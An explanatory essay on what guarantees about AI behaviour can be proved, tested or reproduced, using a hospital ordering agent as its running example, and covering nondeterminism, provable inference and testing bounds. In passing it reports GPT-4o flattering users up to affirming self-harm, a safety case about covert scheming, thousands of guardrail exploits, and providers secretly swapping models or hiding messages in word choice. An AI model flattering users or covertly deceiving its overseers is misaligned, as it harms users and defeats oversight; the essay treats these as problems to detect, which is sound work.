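# Falsifiable and reproducible guarantees of AI behaviour: what can be proved or measured, and where the limits lie

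## What a guarantee about an AI system is

A guarantee about an AI system has three parts: a statement that the system will not do some named thing, or will do it no more often than a stated rate; a proof or statistical bound that supports the statement; and the premises on which that support rests. The statement alone is a safety claim. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long worked with such claims, but they are mostly still missing for general-purpose AI. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which drew on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, concluded in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

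Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, meaning an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, to order medicines. The agent reads stock levels and prescriptions, answers doctors' questions about what is available, and sends purchase orders to suppliers. The managers want the agent never to write to the payroll table in the hospital's database, order above a set quantity, show a record to an unauthorised person, mislead a doctor, or cause harm. These requirements differ greatly in how far anyone could prove them, or even say what a proof would have to establish.

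### The model and the system

The agent contains a model, a trained network that takes in text and returns text. The system is the model plus everything else: the database account, the order form, the standing instructions that the software puts in front of each request, and the filters. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of the computations that use them), while a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act to mean that an agent will typically contain a model and count as a system.

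A guarantee may concern the whole system or the model alone. The payroll wish concerns the system, because if the database administrator gives the agent's account no right to write to the payroll table, the account cannot change it, whatever text the model produces. *AI Safety* (2026) calls the software that controls a model's information, tools, permissions and network connections the harness, and most of what a hospital can easily promise is about the harness. A claim about the model alone is more ambitious. For example, "This network never discloses a diagnosis to someone who writes as a visitor" would have to hold for every such message, and if it did, it would also hold in any other hospital that installed the same network.

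System claims are easier to get, but a model update can invalidate some of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays unchanged after certification, with AI applications built on another company's model, which that company may update outside the application owner's control. The payroll guarantee still holds after such an update, but the hospital can no longer rely on the error rate it measured last spring.

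Being vague about what the system includes can undermine an otherwise careful argument. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it but could not tell whether "AI model" meant the network alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The same question arose in a Chinese court case that Sun and colleagues describe, over obscene output from an app called AlienChat. The court blamed the developer of the system and not the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour.

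### What a claim has to pin down

A specification is a precise, usually mathematical, statement of which behaviour is acceptable. For the second wish, it might be that the quantity on order never exceeds the cap for any drug. The safe envelope is the set of states or actions the system should stay within, which here means all states where the quantity on order for every drug is at or below its cap. The operating conditions are the inputs, users and surroundings the claim covers, such as orders placed through the purchasing software by logged-in staff while the stock database is running.

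A guarantee applies only under its stated operating conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore recommends that a system ideally have a detector that prevents it from running when those conditions are not met, and gives the example of a driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. But detecting fog requires a camera, and if machine-learned software interprets the images, the detector makes errors too. The hospital would have the same difficulty recognising the first week of an epidemic.

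### Seen, bounded, proved

The supplier tells the hospital that the agent does not order above the cap. Three quite different kinds of evidence could support that claim.

Perhaps the supplier's staff tested the system on 500 made-up requests, and every order came out within the cap. This is evidence about those 500 requests, and about others to the extent that they resemble them. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety notes that the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. It cites OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly failed to detect that the model was flattering enough to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

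The testers may instead have bounded the failure rate. They drew 3,000 requests at random from the stream the agent will face and found no failures, so they can state with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in a thousand exceeds the cap. This is a guarantee, but it permits failures. A hospital that places 200 orders a day could see about one every five days without contradicting it. The guarantee also holds only if next year's requests resemble the sample.

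A proof can also show that the event is impossible, provided that stated premises hold. For example, a programmer adds a few lines of code that compare each order with the cap before it is sent, and proves that this code blocks every order above the cap. The proof covers every request, including those nobody has imagined. Its premises are that all orders pass through the code, that the hardware runs it correctly, and that the table of caps is right. The proof does not apply if a pharmacist reads the agent's draft to a supplier over the telephone, because that order bypasses the code.

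Of these, proof supports the broadest claims, but a proof with a false premise can be less informative than a large, honestly conducted test.

Proofs of this sort are worst-case claims, meaning they hold for every input within the operating conditions. A statistical bound is usually an average-case claim about how often something goes wrong across a typical mix of inputs, so it can hide a high error rate on rare inputs. If orders for premature infants make up one in a hundred orders, an agent that gets a tenth of them wrong and everything else right has an overall error rate of one in a thousand. Machine learning tends to produce this pattern because, as the National Academies explain, training usually minimises average error, trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. A medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients can then do badly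 on rural patients or military veterans.

The difference matters even more when there are attackers, because they choose their inputs. Even if a failure is rare in ordinary use, that doesn't protect the hospital from an attacker who can trigger it at will. In one competition cited by the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already on the market.

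A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. If the hospital can have only one, it should choose soundness, even though it may then turn away good systems. Approving the agent after 500 successful trial orders is not a sound procedure, because an agent that fails on the 501st would pass. Soundness is also relative to the specification, so if someone types the cap with an extra zero, a sound verifier can approve an agent that exceeds the intended cap.

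### "Never" and "eventually"

A switched-off agent will never write to the payroll table, over-order or mislead anyone, but the hospital also wants its medicines to arrive.

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) gave the two sorts of requirement the names computer science still uses. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. This sense of "safety" is much narrower than the everyday one and does not depend on danger, so "the corridor lights never turn green" is a safety property.

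Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both ideas precisely. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P, so the violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into an execution in P.

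They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the set of executions whose every finite opening stretch could still continue into P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside S, so that the executions in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every opening stretch has a continuation in L. If the stretch can continue into P, that continuation is in L, and if it cannot, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L. The hospital can therefore, in principle, write any requirement on a single run of its agent as a "never" requirement combined with an "eventually" requirement.

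The distinction between safety and liveness matters because they need different proofs. A safety proof usually uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. In Lamport's example, one process adds messages to a buffer with room for b messages, and another removes them. To prove that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, one checks that this holds initially and that each step preserves it. The proof doesn't require checking each of the enormous number of orders in which the two processes might take their turns. The cap on medicines has the same form, with boxes on order in place of messages. A liveness proof instead needs a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of requests ahead in a queue.

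The halves also differ in whether a finite log can refute them. A log can show that an order exceeded the cap, so that claim is falsifiable, but no finite log can refute "every request is eventually met", because the order might still come later. Adding a deadline makes the second claim falsifiable too. "Every approved request leads to an order within four hours" is a safety property, because any violation happens at an identifiable point, when four hours have passed without an order. In practice, the hospital will want a deadline anyway.

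### Why a trained network is harder than written code

Lamport's method attaches a statement to each point in a program's flowchart, describing what must be true when execution gets there. Programmers can write these statements because they know what each line is for. A network has no comparable points, because it is a very long calculation using numbers set by training, and no line in it deals with doses. Anyone who has the file can read every parameter, but nobody wrote the rules, so nobody can point to the rule about caps and argue that it is right.

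In a learned component, training examples take the place of rules. The National Academies observe that these examples are in effect the component's specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. One therefore has to assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two known cases should get a response between theirs. This assumption can fail in odd ways, as when a system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

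The agent also accepts a far wider range of inputs than a conventional order form. The form takes a drug code and a whole number, so its programmer can reason about all the possibilities at once. The agent reads free text, and perhaps also emails and scanned notes. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels. The hospital is also an open world, where new drugs and diseases appear even within the operating conditions.

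### The five wishes, from exact to vague

The payroll wish is the easiest to make exact, because the database defines every term in "No write operation from the agent's account changes this table." The one real gap is that another program with wider permissions might copy the agent's output into payroll. A careful specification covers that route too.

The quantity cap is nearly as easy to make precise, but the hospital first has to decide whether it counts boxes or tablets, and whether it applies to each order or to a week's total. If it applies only to each order, ten permitted orders can add up to a quantity that would be forbidden in one. Someone with medical knowledge also has to choose the numbers. After that, checking the cap takes only arithmetic.

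A ban on showing records to unauthorised people is harder to specify. "Unauthorised" refers to a policy that changes with every shift and probably has exceptions for emergencies. A record can also leak without appearing on a screen. If the agent tells a curious clerk that a certain drug is reserved for the patient in room 12, the clerk has learned the diagnosis. Ruling out such leaks means requiring that the clerk would have received the same answer had the record been different. This requirement compares two runs of the system, one of them hypothetical, so it falls outside Alpern and Schneider's definitions, which apply to one run at a time. Computer scientists call it a hyperproperty, and it can still be stated exactly.

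"Never misleads a doctor" cannot be defined as exactly, because the bad event takes place in the doctor's mind. A doctor can be misled by a true statement and not be misled by a false one. Some of the literature reviewed by the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes". That definition requires a way to read such beliefs out of a network, and it excludes honest mistakes, which also mislead doctors. The hospital can specify a substitute, for instance that every dose the agent quotes matches the hospital's formulary, its official list of drugs and doses. This guarantee is useful, but it is a different and smaller claim, and the supplier should not sell it as a guarantee that the agent never misleads a doctor.

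The meaning of the last claim, "never causes harm", depends on context. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action may be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another: a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less damage than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. That seems too strong for the claim about the payroll table, which one can check without knowing what the hospital does, but it is right for claims about harm. Restricting the claim to severe harm does not settle its meaning. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's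 argument found no definition of "severe harm" in it and had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

A further difficulty with the fifth wish is that even switching the agent off would not guarantee it, because a medicine that never arrives also harms the patient. A gatekeeper is a component that lets an action through only with a proof that the action meets a specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Even a gatekeeper would need somebody to write down first what counts as harm. The managers can list the harms they fear and write a specification for each, but the list will omit any harm that nobody thought of.

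## What makes a safety claim falsifiable and reproducible

Once the supplier promises that a harm on the managers' list will not happen, the managers need a way to find out if the promise is wrong. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some observation that one could in principle make. He also argued that a single contrary observation can refute a general statement, but no number of agreeing ones can prove it. Even after ten thousand orders within the cap, one order above it would refute the claim that the agent never exceeds the cap. "The agent can be made safe" is not falsifiable, because however many versions fail, the next might succeed.

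Popper also held that a statement is more informative the more it forbids. A supplier can make a claim easy to test by adding conditions, but "never exceeds the cap on weekday mornings for the ten most common drugs" rules out little.

### Where a proof meets observation

Observation cannot refute a theorem. Suppose the proof about the cap is correct, but the June log shows an order for 900 boxes of a drug with a cap of 500. The theorem is still true, but the order shows that at least one of the proof's three premises (about routing, hardware and the table of caps) is false. It does not show which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed experimental prediction likewise counts against the whole group of assumptions behind it.

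The hospital can solve this by testing each premise separately. If a wholesaler received an order that never passed through the code, the premise about routing is false. A pharmacist can compare the table of caps with a signed paper list every month. These tests can also show, before anything goes wrong, that a guarantee has lapsed. If staff telephoned twelve orders to the wholesaler, all within the cap, the safety claim has held so far, but the proof no longer supports it.

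This kind of checking becomes more important as AI systems take over the search for proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit. Ammann also wants monitors that keep testing the premises while a system runs, by checking whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of its surroundings.

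### Claims that nothing can refute

A supplier can make such tests inconclusive without saying anything false, most easily by leaving the property vague. For example, a supplier that promises its agent doesn't mislead doctors can always reply that the doctor misread the answer.

Leaving out the operating conditions also makes a safety claim unfalsifiable. If a hospital agent performs badly for a week during an epidemic, the supplier can say it wasn't designed for epidemics. That may be true, but if the supplier didn't write down this limit beforehand, it could excuse the next failure in the same way by making an exception for night shifts or a new ward.

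A supplier can also change what the claim means after it has failed. It might say that the order for 900 boxes was only a draft, or that the cap was a monthly average. Popper thought that anyone who repairs a theory this way has given up testing it. A supplier can reasonably replace a claim if it admits that the old one failed and doesn't count the old claim's successful tests towards the new one.

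Redefinition is harder to hide if the supplier fixes the wording in advance. One tool for this is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A project page on PyPI, the index of Python software, describes a small example in which testers measured how robust the text watermark SynthID-Text is. They fixed six pass marks, then hashed and timestamped them on 11 October 2026, before the main run. Eight of the twelve outcomes met the marks and four did not, and the testers published every output. The timestamp shows that the pass marks existed by that date, but not that nobody had already run the test, so a dishonest tester could try it in private first and choose the marks to suit the results.

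### The hospital's claim, rewritten

"The hospital agent is safe" is vague, names no conditions and leaves plenty of room for redefinition. A claim that someone could refute might read:

> At most one in 1,000 of the doses that version 4.2 of the purchasing agent quotes will differ from the hospital's formulary. This claim covers answers to logged-in pharmacy staff from 1 March to 31 August, while the stock database is running. Two pharmacists will check 6,000 quoted doses drawn at random from the log. Thirteen or more wrong doses will refute the claim.

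A falsifiable safety claim names the system version, the operating conditions, the property, the bound, the period it covers and the observation that would refute it. A version number such as "4.2" must identify the whole system, so the contract should list the hash of the model file, the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings. The claim ends when the supplier changes any of these.

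The number 13 needs some explanation. A claim about a rate is awkward for Popper, because strictly speaking no finite sample contradicts it. Even 50 wrong doses in a row are possible at a true rate of one in a thousand, just absurdly unlikely. Popper's answer was that investigators should agree beforehand to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. At a true rate of exactly one in a thousand, 6,000 doses would contain about six wrong ones, and 13 or more would turn up in fewer than one such check in a hundred. A stricter hospital could choose a lower number and accept more false alarms. (How far a low count supports the claim is a question for statistical bounds.)

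The claim also specifies who checks it. If only the supplier can read the log, the claim is falsifiable in principle but not by the hospital.

### Three things people call reproducible

If one inspector finds 15 wrong doses, a second inspector should be able to confirm this. People use "reproducible" for three ways of confirming a result, and the same result can pass one and fail another.

Anyone with the proof file, the specification and a proof checker can re-check the certificate for the cap. The result should be the same on any computer in any year, and the check doesn't require access to the hospital.

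Someone can re-run a test by giving the same system the same 500 requests and comparing the answers with those on record. A mismatch suggests that the system has changed or the original record is wrong.

New testers can instead try to reproduce the finding with fresh requests, perhaps in another hospital. This shows whether the result holds beyond the original 500 requests. If those requests all came from adult wards, the supplier could re-run them and get the same result every time without noticing that the agent gets infants' doses wrong.

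With ordinary software, re-running is the trivial one. With language models it often fails.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the reason is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. A tester can switch off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token.

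A re-run can also fail because the company hosting the model has changed it. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists undisclosed changes a host can make: compute with fewer digits, compress the model's working memory of the conversation, prune the weights, substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or edit the prompt. Any of these can alter the answers, and a failed re-run does not show which of them happened, if any.

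Suppose the hospital avoids both problems by running its own copy at temperature zero. The answers can still differ, because of rounding. Computers usually store fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16. In exact arithmetic the position of the brackets in a sum makes no difference, but in double precision

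(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, the computer must store −10^16 + 1, which is −9,999,999,999,999,999. At that size, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds to −10^16 and the 1 disappears. Language models mostly run at much lower precision, so their rounding is coarser.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and processes them on a GPU, a chip with many cores working in parallel. Small programs called kernels carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results.

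The three numbers from the example give different results under the two arrangements, even with the same question, model and settings. On a busy afternoon, one core adds 10^16, −10^16 and 1 in that order and gets 1. At night, one core holds 10^16, another adds −10^16 and 1, and the combined result is 0. The discrepancies in a real network are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

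*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to the other requests a server is handling, rather than to chance in which core finishes first, as engineers had often assumed. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit, and the calculation that produces a model's answer normally has no step whose order depends on which core finishes first. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what others are asking at that moment, so the server looks random to them.

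To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The company fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case was attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Ordinary kernels split the earlier tokens into equal pieces to spread them over several cores, and the number of pieces varies with the load. For example, they might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernels fix the size of a piece instead. With pieces of 256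 tokens, the cuts always fall in the same places, and the last piece holds the remaining 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab tested a smaller model on one GPU. A job of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement.

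Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that they suit real services badly, because a single request that needs an exactly reproducible answer sends the whole batch through the slower kernels. In one measurement this cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found batch-invariant matrix multiplication up to 36.2 times slower in the worst case. It proposes padding every batch to the same shape instead, which is faster and works because most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models. The work DeepSeek put into those kernels helps explain the difference, since *LLM-42* notes that fast batch-invariant kernels need extensive work for each model and each type of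 hardware.

It may also be possible to make answers reproducible by keeping better records, without changing the kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified serving software on rented GPUs and found that answers repeat bit for bit when the GPU type, the software versions, the number format, the way the GPUs divide the work, and the batch size are fixed. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were certain kernels for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the calculation for several types of NVIDIA GPU, so an auditor would not need the same chips. Most tests of this program covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters,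 plus one complete pass through it.

Fixed kernels alone are not enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache determine what the kernels receive, so the whole serving system has to behave identically. The comparison is exact only if both parties run the same setup. *DiFR* (2025) observes that real providers use different GPUs and their own kernels, and looks for ways to check those providers despite the remaining noise.

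Exactness matters most when the provider may be cheating, because a dishonest provider can hide unauthorised activity within the small mismatches an auditor has to tolerate. Cankaya's examples include secret messages encoded in word choice and extra computation added to a batch.

### Stable rates, unstable answers

For most purposes, the hospital doesn't need identical answers. A rate can be reproduced even when individual results vary, as when a die shows six about a sixth of the time. If the chance of the "New York City" wording is 8 in 1,000 and the answers are independent, a fresh set of 1,000 answers will include 3 to 14 with that wording about 97% of the time, although nobody can predict which ones. The hospital's claim about doses is also about a rate. If that rate has stayed the same, a second pair of pharmacists with a new sample will find different mistakes but a similar number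 of them.

That last condition can fail because the rate depends on the whole setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's measured accuracy as well as its wording. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a small early difference can grow over their long chains of thought. A test report that gives an error rate without the hardware and serving software therefore omits some of the operating conditions.

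Rates also don't help the hospital investigate a single incident. If the agent quoted a fatal dose on 14 May, it will want to replay that exact run, which requires the records Cankaya describes.

### Showing which model ran

All of this assumes that the model used on the ward is the one that was tested. Ammann raises the same problem for proofs, where someone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

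If the hospital holds the network file, it can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report. This takes minutes and shows almost conclusively whether the file is the network that was tested. The check doesn't help with a hosted model, because a provider can publish the hash of the tested network and answer requests with another that is cheaper to run.

Hardware attestation deals with that by having the processor compute a hash of the software it loads and sign the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The hospital checks the signature, but it has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted a key.

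An auditor who has the weights can also re-run a sample of requests. *TOPLOC* allows for rounding differences by storing a fingerprint of the network's intermediate values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, the fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms across different types of GPU. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes something similar for states that don't trust each other. The operator first commits to records of everything the machines did, and inspectors then pick random entries to re-run on isolated computers. An operator who knew the sample before committing could behave well on just those entries. If an operator swapped the model on one request in a hundred, 300 random checks would have only about a 5% chance of missing it.

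A cryptographic proof of inference needs neither a trusted chip nor an auditor with the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. For each request, it runs the network and produces evidence that every intermediate number follows correctly from the ones before. The checker treats these steps as an enormous system of equations and tests random combinations of them instead of each one separately. A single false equation would almost certainly show up. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the chance of cheating successfully in any one round at 2^−103, assuming an ideal hash function. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

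South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret weights had reached a stated score on a test. Adding a proof for each reply would let the hospital confirm that the model answering its doctors is the one that reached that score.

Until recently, this took too long to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The table compares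 zkLLM, FlashProve and Solberg's system, Sable. The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 388 s per inference | about 110 tokens per second | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
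| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB per 1,024-token request | 141 MB per 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 17 s | 19 s |
| Keeps weights secret | yes | yes | no |

Producing a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much, measured against its own serving software. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A hospital that wanted a proof of that size for each of its 200 daily orders would pay about $13 a day. A provider with millions of users could hardly prove every request, and would probably prove a random sample.

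Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random draws and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

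FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, so both systems replace the network with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A hospital that tested the original and then bought proofs about the whole-number version would have to repeat its tests on that version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this substitution with proofs for ordinary floating-point serving, but the work is at an early stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

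The proof systems also have parts that must be taken on trust. Anthropic's team proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, and somebody still has to read the Lean statements to check whether they do.

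A proof of inference also covers only the network's calculation, not the database permissions or the code that enforces the cap. It does not show that the prompt was the one the hospital approved unless the statement includes the prompt. Song lists hidden prompts among the things customers of closed models cannot currently check. The hospital should therefore ask for a hash of the standing instructions as well as the commitment to the weights.

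## What testing can bound

Once the hospital has confirmed that the ward is using the model the supplier tested, it can ask what the test results guarantee. Even a run with no failures, the best possible test result, is compatible with a surprising number of failures later.

Suppose each use of the system fails with probability p, independently of every other use. Then n tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

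(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p and that of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures a day. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million tests without a failure, and still allows ten failures a day. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the same claim would then need 4.7 million tests.

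### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

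Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in failure rate from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one at a time. For one program, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply count the testing done before the repair.

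In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

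t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a one in eleven chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

A supplier may also have other evidence, such as its record. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to a record: if a company's first eight products all met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its own. That is encouraging, but far too weak to support a claim of one in a billion. Combining a good record with a clean test helps only somewhat more.

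The hospital also cannot claim one failure in a million by installing two agents that each fail once in a thousand and requiring them to agree. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the agents fail independently. Both 1993 papers reject this assumption for separately written programs, because an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If one prescription in a thousand has a smudged dose and both agents misread it the same way, the pair fails as often as either agent alone.

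Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They set this exception aside because flight computers take in ten or more inputs a second. The hospital's agent is much closer to the exception, since it receives 200 orders a day, or about one every seven minutes. Three million real orders would take 41 years, but 100 copies of the agent, each taking ten seconds an order, could process 3 million simulated orders in three and a half days.

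Marking the orders is then the slow part. A pharmacist who checks one order a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. The hospital could use another model to mark the orders, but the bound must then account for that model's mistakes. If it overlooks half of all failures, a run in which it finds none supports a bound no tighter than 6/n.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

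Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence, because injury crashes are common enough to compare. Deaths are much rarer, so the same miles give only weak evidence about them.

An injury rate also leaves out failures that hurt nobody. Suppose several driverless cars drive into a construction closure on a freeway, and none of them hits anything. The injury rate would not change, even though workers on that road could have died. Such a case would also cast doubt on the assumption that failures are independent, because cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way. A thousand cars on one road therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials. Since Waymo updates its software, a figure for several years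 of driving also covers several versions of the system, not just the current one.

### Conformal risk control

A hospital that can adjust the system can also use the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level.

Suppose the agent attaches a confidence score to each dose it quotes, and the software sends every dose with a score below a threshold λ to a pharmacist. A wrong dose that goes out unchecked counts as a loss of 1, and anything else as 0. Raising λ can never increase the loss. The hospital takes n past requests with known answers and chooses the lowest λ at which

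(total loss on the n requests + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest rate of unchecked wrong doses the hospital will tolerate. By the theorem, the expected loss on the next request is then at most α. With 999 past requests and α = 1%, the hospital raises the threshold until no more than nine wrong doses would have gone out unchecked.

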